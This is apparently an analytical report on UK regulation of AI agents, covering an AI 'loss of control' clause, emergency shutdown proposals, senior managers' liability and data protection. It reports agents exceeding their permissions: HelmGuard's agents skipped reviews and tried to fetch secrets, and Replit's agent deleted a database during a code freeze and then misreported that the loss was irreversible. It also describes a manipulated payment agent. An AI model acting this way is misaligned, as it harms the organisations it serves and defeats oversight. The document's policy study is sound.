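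It is less clear whether the company that trained the model could be a critical supplier. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it could be if an energy company or data centre used its model, even one that anyone can download and adapt. The Bill as introduced covers only companies that supply an operator directly, so this is plausible if the energy company buys the model from the developer, but doubtful if the developer has only published the model or licensed it to an integrator.

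To change this, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, that would have covered goods and services supplied "through one or more intermediaries". Without such a change, the vendor in the invented case would probably avoid designation simply because the integrator stood between it and the water company. That would be a poor reason, since a fault in the model could affect every company using it, however many contracts separated them from the vendor.

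Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones instead proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the Bill's definition of a digital service, to find out whether that definition already covered AI agents and language models, according to UK Parliament. A vendor that sells access to a model over the internet might count as a cloud computing service, but the definition of that service was written for companies that rent out computing power. It would be unwise for a vendor to assume that the regime doesn't cover it, or for its customers to assume that it does.

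### The clause on AI agents

For most of the Bill's passage, ministers discussed AI mainly as something attackers might use. On 5 February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether an autonomous system had failed in a way not previously seen in that sector, even if someone had prevented the damage. Narayan replied that the Bill was technology-agnostic, and Spencer withdrew the amendment (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

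The government changed its approach after AI agents acted against outsiders in July. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the Bill could protect essential services against "loss of control" as well as cyber attacks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Its stated purpose was to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

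Miller, the chief technology officer of the security company HelmGuard, describes the resulting clause as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Smith describes a much broader power, which would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and sanction those that refused, wherever in the world they were.

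The two descriptions are compatible. The integrator and the developer may hold much of the evidence about an agent's actions, so an information-gathering power that covered only the operator would miss it. Somebody would also have to test the model to find out whether it would do the same thing again.

Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow, so companies will not know for some time exactly what they may have to hand over and when. The clause could help establish what an agent did and why, but it would not decide which company pays for the damage.

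Narayan also announced that officials were working with the NCSC and AISI to plan how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. That plan and the clause depend on each other, because a response team can do little without a right to the evidence.

#### What counts as losing control

Miller's main criticism is that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. Miller also reports that when Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. This is worrying because an operator dealing with an incident needs to know at the time whether the clause covers it.

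What the clause covers depends on what losing control of an agent means. It might mean that the agent broke its instructions or escaped its limits. That would cover the July incidents but not the pumping station, where the agent stayed within its goal and permissions. It might instead mean that nobody could stop the agent. That would not cover the pumping station either, because an engineer at the water company could have stopped the agent at any time that night, had one been watching.

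The clause would more easily cover the shutdown if losing oversight included never having arranged any. Narayan's October statement gives some support to this broader reading, because it refers to agents that "behave unexpectedly" as well as agents that act beyond their instructions. The regulations should settle the point explicitly. Otherwise the companies that did the least to supervise their agents would have the best argument that the clause did not apply to them.

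#### Near misses

Miller also argues that the Bill does too little about near misses. HelmGuard monitored its own agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. This caused no incident, so a company in the same position could choose whether to report it.

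HelmGuard has a commercial interest in persuading businesses to watch their agents more closely, but the criticism has merit. Narayan himself gave near-miss reporting as an example of what the government was considering. Other safety regimes rely on such reports, and UK aviation rules require them for many events in which nobody was hurt. If an agent tries to open the wrong valve and fails only because it lacks a password, a regulator can learn a good deal from the attempt about what might happen later.

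Miller may slightly overstate the gap. The Bill's wider reporting duty would cover some breaches that could have had a significant impact but had not yet done so. An operator might therefore have to report an agent that got into a pump control system and then did nothing, but probably not one that failed to get in.

A duty to report every blocked attempt could send twelve regulators more reports than they could read, because agents can try a great many things in a night. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports only when an agent tried, without authority, to change a system that an essential service depends on. Regulators need this information because they know little about where infrastructure companies use AI. RAND Europe and AISI's monitoring project may help with that, but it is research and does not oblige anyone to report.

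#### Ministers' discretion and foreign developers

Smith objects that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion and that they introduced it too late for proper scrutiny. The government tabled it at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected the following Monday to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs debated the clause in November, but judging by the exchange with Onwurah, the debate left the central term unclear.

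Peers were already uneasy about how much the Bill left to ministers. An amendment that UK Parliament published before the AI clause existed would have removed a power to change part of the future Act by regulations. It followed a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines such powers.

The government says ministers must consult before using the Bill's other powers, and Parliament must approve the resulting regulations. Ministers also cannot use these powers to create criminal offences or to regulate anything unrelated to network and information systems. The government set out these safeguards in November 2025, almost a year before it tabled the AI clause. If they also apply to regulations under that clause, they answer much of the objection about discretion. They do less to address the lack of time, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject such regulations, not amend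 them.

Smith is also concerned that developers may respond by keeping their best models out of the UK. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers released 7% of models later in the UK than in the United States, or not in the UK at all. The equivalent figure for the EU was 11%. This is weak evidence against the clause. The UK delays occurred without any general AI statute, so something else must have caused them, and the figures do not show how much a duty to explain incidents would add.

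Ministers share the concern, though. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, argued in early December that the UK could lose access to the most advanced models if it forced developers by law to accept independent testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away, Business Secretary says*. His argument is in tension with a clause that, if Smith is right, lets the government require tests.

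The most likely explanation is that ministers want to keep the power in reserve. AISI already tests some models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, before release by agreement with their developers. The government depends on developers' goodwill for this early access, so it has a reason not to use compulsion often. But the case for compulsion would be much stronger after a serious failure at an essential service, because the public would already have been harmed and the developer might have a reason to stay silent.

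### Proposals that ministers did not adopt

#### Emergency shutdown

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the proposal, but the government did not. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged an order in the High Court.

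UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have required official reports on emergencies to consider causes such as autonomous AI systems carrying out cyber attacks or escaping human oversight.

Lord Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mark Boost of the cloud company Civo welcomed it but thought the UK's dependence on foreign technology was the bigger problem. MPs had already voted on that subject, rejecting by 255 to 77 a requirement for the government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

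Boost's point matters for agents because closing a British data centre will not stop a water company's agent if its model runs on servers in the United States. Closing the wrong one could also cut off hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the problem. A quick way to cut one agent's access to the pumps would help the pumping station much more than a national switch.

The Bill would give ministers a narrower power to direct regulators and regulated companies to take targeted and proportionate action against an imminent threat to national security. Ministers might use it to make an operator disconnect a dangerous agent, but it would not help with an ordinary commercial failure such as the one at the pumping station.

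#### A single regulator

Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the system of separate regulators. It would have had a wide remit and could have recommended adding new sectors as threats changed. Mondaq reports that Lord Holmes supported the idea and the government rejected it. Ministers argue for separate regulators because sectors use different technology and face different risks. An inspector who understands water treatment could probably judge a pump control system better than a generalist could.

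Agents weaken this argument somewhat, because one vendor's model may schedule pumps, hospital appointments and trains. If it developed the same fault in all three, three regulators might each see one puzzling incident. The government intends to improve consistency by setting priorities for all the regulators and letting them share more information. This could work, but only if someone is assigned to compare the reports. The NCSC is the obvious candidate because it would receive every report under the Bill.

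#### Personal liability for executives

Peers also debated whether executives should be personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. The NIS Regulations place the main duties, and the fines, on the organisation. Personal liability would give executives a strong reason to ask what an agent could do before approving it. It could also encourage them to have a junior colleague sign the approval instead, so it would work only if the law specified which executives were answerable. Ministers could not easily add criminal liability later, because the Bill's powers to update the regime do not allow new offences.

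### The pumping station under the current rules and the Bill

If the invented water company supplies more than 200,000 people, it is an operator of an essential service. In England, the Drinking Water Inspectorate would lead the questioning. If the station were near Glasgow, the Drinking Water Quality Regulator for Scotland would lead it instead.

Suppose also that the agent closes the station at 2 a.m. and the company finds out at 6 a.m., when customers start to ring. Under the current Regulations, the company has 72 hours from 6 a.m. to report the incident, if the loss of water is serious enough. Under the Bill, it would have 24 hours to give the first notice. The four-hour delay would not count against the deadline, but it would be evidence about the company's security measures, since a regulator could ask why customers found the fault before the company did.

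The company would struggle to defend those measures, because it let an agent close a station without approval and had no fixed limit in the pump controls to prevent this. Its best defence would be that it relied on a specialist integrator, tested the agent carefully and had a workable plan for restoring the supply. Even if that did not clear the company, it might reduce the fine.

The integrator currently has no duty under the NIS Regulations for this work, even though it designed the agent and set its permissions. Under the Bill, it could count as a managed service provider if it were large enough and continued to maintain the agent. The Information Commission could then examine its security separately. The vendor would probably remain outside the regime, though ministers might be able to use the AI clause to require information from it if the shutdown counted as a loss of oversight or control.

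There is a case for holding the water company responsible even though other companies designed the system. It was the only one of the three that knew what would happen to the town if the station stopped, and it could have refused to connect the agent to the pumps. But it faces the regulator alone, which may seem unfair, especially when the fault lies in the model, which it could not inspect. The Bill reduces this problem where integrators are involved but does much less about vendors that supply a service through another company.

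Any fine would go to the Treasury, not to the customers who lost their water. It would come on top of the £4 million loss.

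## Banks: named senior managers and critical suppliers

Across the UK, the law already lets financial regulators act against a firm's executives as well as the firm. If a water company breaks the NIS Regulations, the company pays the fine, and the executive who approved its AI agent usually pays nothing. Peers have debated rules for infrastructure companies similar to those in finance.

The rules do not mention agents. Under them, it is fairly easy to identify someone who must explain what a bank's agent did, but much harder to determine how careful that person had to be. The rules have little direct effect on the company that trained the model.

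### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for shared decisions. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. Payment and e-money companies authorised under separate rules have been outside it, and this gap matters now that agents are starting to make payments. The FCA enforces the regime alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

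A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before taking the job. The firm gives the regulator a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that person answers for. Banks also keep a map of how the statements fit together, so that every part of the business has a named person responsible for it. Below the senior managers, the firm certifies each year that staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them. These staff include people who approve trading algorithms, so finance already has some experience of naming the person responsible for a piece of software.

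A regulator can punish a senior manager under the "duty of responsibility" if it proves four things:

- the person was a senior manager
- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the person was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

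Parliament planned to make senior bankers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016. The regulator must now prove all four points.

Regulators can also act against senior managers under their conduct rules. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with the rules. A breach requires "personal culpability", meaning that the manager acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard. In either case, the regulator can fine managers, publicly censure them or ban them from senior jobs in finance.

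The FCA judges "reasonable steps" case by case, comparing what the manager did with what a competent person in the same role would have done at the time, without hindsight. The most useful precedent for agents is probably TSB's failed move to a new IT platform in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. A supplier had built the platform and relied on many other companies to run it, and the PRA found that Abarca had not made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. No AI was involved, but an executive who accepts a vendor's word that an agent is safe takes a similar risk.

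HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets a target of cutting the regime's burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability "robust", so the reforms are unlikely to release senior managers from responsibility for AI agents.

### An agent that releases payments

In this invented example, a bank buys an agent to deal with payments that its fraud filters have held. The agent can release payments and change customers' contact details. Criminals posing as customers email the bank and ask it to change the phone numbers on the customers' accounts. The agent makes the changes, texts each new number to confirm the held payment, receives a "yes" and releases the money. It releases £2 million this way over one weekend.

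A regulator would start with the bank, which must have adequate systems and controls. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Losing money to criminals is not in itself a breach. But banks do not normally let one employee change a phone number and then rely on it as proof of identity, and letting an agent do both without an independent check would probably be a breach.

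The regulator would then read the statements of responsibilities. At this bank, four people might have to answer.

| Senior manager | Likely responsibility | What a regulator might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Head of retail banking | Payments and customer accounts | Why could the agent release money without approval? |
| Chief operations officer | Technology systems | Who tested the agent, and who could stop it at the weekend? |
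| Chief risk officer | The bank's risk controls | Did anyone assess the two permissions together? |
| Chief executive | Dividing responsibilities among the others | Did the statements leave a gap? |

Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk, so the head of retail banking could not treat the agent as purely a technology matter. The conduct rules let a senior manager delegate work to an appropriate person and oversee it. But an agent is not a person in law, so the head of retail banking would probably have to show that they had delegated sensibly to whoever ran the agent.

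Suppose the bank tested the two tasks separately but never together, nobody watched the agent at weekends, and the head of retail banking approved it after reading a two-page summary. A competent manager would probably have asked what the agent could do with both permissions. The regulator would have a good case against the head of retail banking and perhaps the chief operations officer. Its case against the chief risk officer would be weaker if the risk team had asked to test the tasks together and the business had refused.

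The regulator would have to prove that the manager did too little to prevent or stop the breach, but not why the model relied on the emails. Missing records could help it prove this. A manager who says that nobody can tell why the agent acted as it did may be describing their own failure, because someone chose to deploy the agent without adequate logs.

### What would count as reasonable steps

Addleshaw Goddard reads the older enforcement cases as requiring senior managers to consider what a new AI tool is for, what it depends on, how staff test and approve it, and how well it performs afterwards. For the invented bank, useful evidence would include:

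- a dated record of why the bank chose an agent, what it could do alone and what might go wrong
- tests of the whole sequence of actions, including attempts to deceive the agent
- a cap on the value of payments the agent could release without a person's approval
- regular figures on its errors, and a record of what the manager did when they rose
- a rehearsed way to stop the agent and process held payments by hand.

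Most of these are ordinary management records. None requires the manager to understand how the model works internally, though the manager may need expert help to judge whether the tests were any good. The dates matter because a risk assessment written after the loss would show little about what the manager knew beforehand.

Even a careful manager cannot be sure of avoiding personal blame. Addleshaw Goddard gives the hypothetical example of a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot and advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the time customers wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases it reaches the same outcome as before, but in the other 5% it fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but accepts that the point is arguable.

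Whether the manager is at fault should depend largely on what they did about the 5%. The warning shows the manager took advice, but it also makes the harm foreseeable. If the bank could have detected the likely failures and sent them to a person, approving the tool without that check looks careless. If nobody could have spotted the failures in advance, the manager has a better defence, at least until the first complaints arrive. The duty also covers continuing breaches, so a manager who acted reasonably in January could be at fault by March.

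### Why AI has no single owner

The FCA and PRA told the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise financial policy and regulation, that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. Many firms will look first to the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology. But an agent that releases payments or settles insurance claims also concerns the senior manager for that area of the business. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* predicts that most, if not all, senior managers will have some responsibility for overseeing AI, and advises firms to record this in the managers' statements of responsibilities.

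A single "head of AI" would give a regulator one person to call, but that person would probably know less about payment fraud than the head of retail banking, who might then feel free to stop asking questions. The PRA's rules on model risk are a reasonable compromise. Under them, certain larger banks must give one senior manager overall responsibility for how the bank manages its models, but the business areas stay responsible for the models they use.

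When managers share ownership of an agent, each may assume another has checked it. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. A bank could go further and divide responsibility for each agent's risks by decision. The head of retail banking might be responsible for the decision to let the agent release money, and the chief operations officer for the means of stopping it.

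### Three reports in 2026, and the guidance that followed

The Treasury Committee reported on 20 January that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and that uncertainty about personal liability might be holding back adoption. The Committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, but did not ask for a new accountability regime. The guidance should include the level of assurance that senior managers need before they use AI that might harm consumers.

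In July, the FCA published the Mills Review, which was led by Sheldon Mills and drew on 140 written submissions. No firm argued for changing the accountability model. Mills agreed that the model still works, but found that it comes under strain as people do less. The review describes five human roles and concludes that the regime works well in three of them, where a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it or takes its recommendations. Oversight gets harder when AI prepares an action for a person to authorise. The "pressure point" comes when the AI acts within set limits and a person only monitors it, as at the invented bank. The senior manager is still clearly accountable in that role, but it is harder to show that anyone had meaningful control.

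Mills therefore recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and set stronger expectations for showing that controls work after deployment. These recommendations are sound, but they leave the FCA with the harder task of deciding how much testing or monitoring would be enough for an agent that moves money.

The Treasury published the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) a week later. Two independent advisers, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, wrote it, so its recommendations are not government policy. Rees and Dhawan call for clear information on how the SM&CR and other rules apply to common uses of agents. They also find that existing legal and regulatory frameworks do not make responsibility for payments clear enough when several agents and companies take part in one transaction. They propose standards for identifying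 agents, checking their authority and assigning liability. The government has since changed, but techUK's commentary, also titled *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, says the work should continue.

On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. This follows a promise it made in March in response to the Committee, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and to seek information and expertise when they need it. It found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it, and that adding governance later left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

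In November the FCA addressed agents directly. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they build or buy an AI system. Firms have to show they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls they need, in real time and under stress. They also have to consider whether to accept payments that a customer's own agent instructs, and what liabilities that would create.

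This meets part of the Committee's request. The FCA has confirmed who is accountable and illustrated good practice, but its October document creates no new expectations, so a manager still has to infer the required level of assurance from examples. The FCA is also working on a framework for agents that covers identity, delegated authority and accountability.

Legal 500 reports that the FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. If the invented bank had stopped the agent just before it released the money, the bank might still have had to report the attempt, whereas an infrastructure company in the same position might not.

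### Buying an agent from a supplier

Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm that hands an important function to a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations, and its senior staff cannot delegate their responsibility to the supplier. The firm has to choose the supplier carefully, supervise the work and keep enough expertise to do so. Separate rules on operational resilience require it to identify its important services, decide how much disruption to them is tolerable and plan for failures, including a supplier's.

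So the hypothetical bank could not answer the regulator by citing the vendor's marketing claims. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA's message is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or large language models. The bank may be able to recover money from the vendor, but it would still be responsible to the regulator.

The rule is strict because the bank chose to give the agent access to its customers' money. It is also hard to comply with. Firms told Mills that they expect to remain responsible for outcomes, but that many have limited visibility of the models they buy and limited control over them. Requiring a bank to keep enough expertise does not help much if the supplier changes the model and will not say what changed, though the bank can still narrow the agent's permissions or refuse to use it.

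The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, takes a similar approach. Its 2021 quality standard for audit firms, ISQM (UK) 1, requires a firm to make sure that the technology it uses is appropriate, even if an outside company supplied it. The standard also makes the firm's chief executive or managing partner ultimately accountable for the whole quality system. It does not mention AI agents, but an audit firm that relied on one would be responsible for that choice.

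The FRC has some influence over banks' use of agents through the UK Corporate Governance Code, although it does not supervise that use. Under the code, for financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards of many listed companies should declare whether their most important controls were effective, or explain why they have not made the declaration. If a listed bank relies on an agent to decide which suspicious payments to release, its directors may have to examine that agent before they sign the declaration.

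### Critical third parties

A single bank can do little about a supplier that the whole industry depends on. The critical third parties regime gives regulators some direct power over such suppliers. HM Treasury can designate a company if the failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee those services. They can demand information, assess its resilience and make rules for the company. They can also censure it publicly or restrict its services, but they cannot fine it.

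The regulators' rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025 but applied to no firms until the first designations in July 2026. The Treasury designated five more firms in the autumn, as Wraight (2026) reported on 17 November in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

| Group | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
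| Autumn 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

The first group sells cloud computing and other technology. The second is more varied and includes suppliers of investment software and payment services. BlackRock, for example, is on the list as the supplier of Aladdin, a widely used investment management platform, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Designation covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and the government expects the number of designated companies to stay small.

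None of the nine designated companies is on the list specifically for supplying AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. But Google develops its own models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to AI models through their cloud services. The regulators oversee that access only if they treat it as one of the systemic services, so a bank's contract with a designated company does not necessarily mean that a regulator has examined the model.

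Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might later need to designate specific AI firms. Rees and Dhawan want the Treasury and regulators to assess critical AI and cloud providers as a high priority. Both advisers work for banks, which would gain from closer scrutiny of their suppliers, but their concern about relying on a few global companies is reasonable. techUK thinks the recommendation could eventually extend to developers of the most advanced models, although the plan does not directly propose this.

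Designating a model developer would help most with failures that affect many firms at once. Mills gives the example of an outage or security breach at a developer whose model several banks use. Mills also warns that banks using similar models might all tighten lending or withdraw from the same customers at the same time, even if each model worked as designed. Senior managers at any one bank could not predict this from their own records.

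The regime would have done little for the invented bank. The model was available all weekend and did what its permissions allowed, so there was no disruption for a resilience rule to address. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports that the regulators say designation does not relieve banks of their own duties to check suppliers and plan for failures. Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government to widen the regime beyond systemic risks. Otherwise, it will supervise the reliability of a few suppliers more than the quality of their agents' decisions.

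### Whether personal accountability helps

The best argument for naming individuals is that fining a large bank may not change anyone's behaviour. A firm racing its competitors to automate can treat penalties as a cost of growth, which its shareholders will pay. Mills argues that personal accountability could counter this, because an executive cannot pass an industry ban on to shareholders. Holding executives responsible is also fairer than blaming an employee whose job is to watch hundreds of automated decisions, because executives have the power to refuse the agent or pay for better controls.

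However, a senior manager may have much to lose if an agent fails and little to gain if it works, and so may have good reason to delay a tool that would serve customers better. The evidence that this happens is mixed. The Treasury Committee heard that fear of liability might be slowing adoption in some areas, but most of the firms that answered the Bank of England and FCA's survey in full had deployed agents. Very few had given them broad autonomy. Personal liability may partly explain this, but so may doubts about the technology, and in either case caution about letting software move customers' money is hardly a failure of regulation.

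The more serious objection is that senior managers answer for models they cannot inspect. Addleshaw Goddard points out that detailed checks on a proprietary "black box" may be unrealistic. The law partly addresses this by requiring only reasonable steps. The head of retail banking did not need the vendor's training data to see that an agent should not both change a phone number and rely on it. But if a vendor changed its model without telling the bank and a well-tested agent began to fail, the bank's executives would be questioned first, while the people who made the change would probably be outside the SM&CR.

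Rees and Dhawan propose a voluntary scheme in which qualified assessors would check AI suppliers against common standards, and regulators might accept the certificate as evidence of basic due diligence. This would spare each bank from repeating the same checks, and might give executives information that a vendor would not show to every customer. Each bank would still have to manage the risks of its own use. A certificate for the model would not have revealed the invented bank's mistake, which was the combination of permissions it gave the agent. A worked example from the FCA showing how much testing is enough before an agent can move money would help senior managers avoid such mistakes more than another reminder of who is accountable.

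## Personal data: who answers when an agent leaks or deletes it

Under data protection law, responsibility falls mainly on whichever organisation decided why and how to use the personal data, so two companies can be responsible for different things the same agent did. A bank has to record in advance which executive is responsible for its agent, and a financial regulator can look this up, but data protection law has no equivalent document.

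The main rules are in the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, which apply throughout the UK and in almost every sector. The regulator is the Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner in autumn 2026 and is still known as the ICO. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, including a name and job title in a list of business contacts.

### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

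A controller decides the purposes and means of using personal data, or roughly why and how it is used. Organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions, as a payroll company does for an employer.

Accountability means that an organisation is responsible for complying with the law and must be able to demonstrate that it does, according to the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. A controller that cannot show what its agent did with a customer's file has a problem even if the agent did nothing wrong.

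Whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on the facts. A contract that calls a vendor a processor is evidence of what the parties intended, but the ICO or a court will look at who actually made the decisions. If a processor decides the purposes and means of processing for itself, the UK GDPR treats it as a controller for that use of the data.

A business that deploys an agent will nearly always be a controller, because it chose the task. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) points out that the business may have no real control over what the agent collects along the way. But the ICO said in a January 2026 report on agents that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. A business can therefore break data protection law through its agent without anyone there knowing what the agent was doing,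 whereas under the criminal law on hacking a prosecutor has to prove what somebody knew.

### When a vendor or integrator becomes a controller

A supplier's role depends on what it does with the customer's data.

| What the supplier does | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Sells software that runs on the customer's machines, and never handles the data | Neither controller nor processor |
| Hosts or maintains the agent, and handles data only as the customer instructs | Processor |
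| Runs the model to which that processor sends the data | Sub-processor |
| Uses the data to train or improve its own products | Controller for that use |
| Decides with the customer what data the agent will use, and why | Joint controller |

The fourth row shows the most common way for a vendor to become a controller. A vendor that reads a customer's records to fix a fault is still a processor, but if it keeps those records to train its next model, it is pursuing its own purpose and needs its own legal justification.

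Integrators are harder to classify. Most will be processors if they can see the customer's data while installing or maintaining an agent, but they also tend to choose the agent's permissions. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that some developers told the ICO they were controllers only for initial development, maintenance and security, and that other companies were controllers for anything downstream. The ICO replied that organisations should interpret "controller" broadly. It added that decisions about protocols, permissions and access controls may count as deciding the means of processing, so whoever makes them may take on a controller's responsibilities.

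A company that decides which records an agent can open makes a decision that matters a great deal to the people in those records, which is some reason to treat it as a controller. But processors have always been free to choose technical details, and an integrator that enters the settings its customer asked for has decided little. A sensible test would be whether the customer understood the access and chose it. If the integrator switched everything on without the customer knowing, it looks much more like a controller.

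### Security, breach reports, fines and compensation

Controllers and processors each have their own duty to keep personal data secure. Legal 500 reports that the ICO expects an agent's level of autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk. It also suggests that deployers register an owner and a set purpose for each agent. Much of this resembles the NCSC's advice, but the ICO can fine a company whose security is inadequate.

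Before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment must describe the planned use, consider whether that use is necessary, and set out the risks and the measures to reduce them. Controllers will need one for many agents that handle customers' or employees' records. A processor has to help, but the controller remains responsible.

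A personal data breach includes the accidental loss, destruction or alteration of data, as well as a leak. An agent that wipes a database can therefore cause a breach even if no outsider sees the data. The controller must report a breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must tell them too. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, but does not have to report it to the ICO.

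Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the basic principles, people's rights or the rules on automated decisions. For most other duties, including a processor's security duty, the limit is £8.7 million or 2%. The ICO first fined a processor in March 2025, when it ordered Advanced Computer Software Group, an NHS supplier, to pay £3.07 million. Attackers had got in through an account without multi-factor authentication and taken data about 79,404 people. An integrator that protects an agent's credentials badly also risks a fine, even though its customer is the controller.

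People who suffer damage, including distress, can claim compensation. A controller is liable for damage from processing that breaks the law. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the law places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. If both are responsible for the same damage, the claimant can recover full compensation from either, and any indemnity in their contract affects only how they share the cost afterwards.

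### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025 an agent deleted a live database that it had been told to leave alone. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI system. He was using Replit, whose platform supplied the agent and hosted the app and its database of business contacts. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

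Lemkin posted on 18 July that the agent had deleted the database the day before, during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent called this a "catastrophic failure on my part" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). It wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. The data was recovered, and The Stack found that Replit's "quick start" documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

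Most of what anyone knows about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies. The replies are weak evidence of why it happened, since the agent was wrong even about whether the data was gone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. The company announced fixes that included separating development databases from live ones and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Separating the databases is the better protection, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

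If Lemkin's company had been a UK business, it would have been the controller, because it chose to keep a list of executives and decided what to use the list for. Replit would probably have been its processor, because it hosted the data and ran the agent for the company's purposes. Deleting the list would not have made Replit a controller, since the deletion served no purpose of Replit's.

The customer would have had to answer to the ICO first. An investigator would ask why it had let an experimental tool work on real people's details, and whether it had a backup. The customer's best argument would be that it had ordered a freeze. A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's instructions, and "change nothing without permission" is a very clear instruction. Replit would then have had to explain why its platform enforced a freeze only by telling the agent about it. On these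 facts, Replit's security looks like the more serious failure.

The ICO would be unlikely to fine either company, though, because the database held business contacts, no outsider is known to have obtained them, and Replit restored them. The customer would have had to keep an internal record of the breach but might not have had to report it. But for a while it would have believed the data was lost for good, because the agent said so. A business in that position should check with the supplier's staff at once, as the 72 hours for reporting a breach will already be running.

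Replit is also a US company, and the UK GDPR applies directly to overseas processors only in some circumstances. The UK customer might therefore have been the only company the ICO could easily pursue.

### Decisions made solely by automated means

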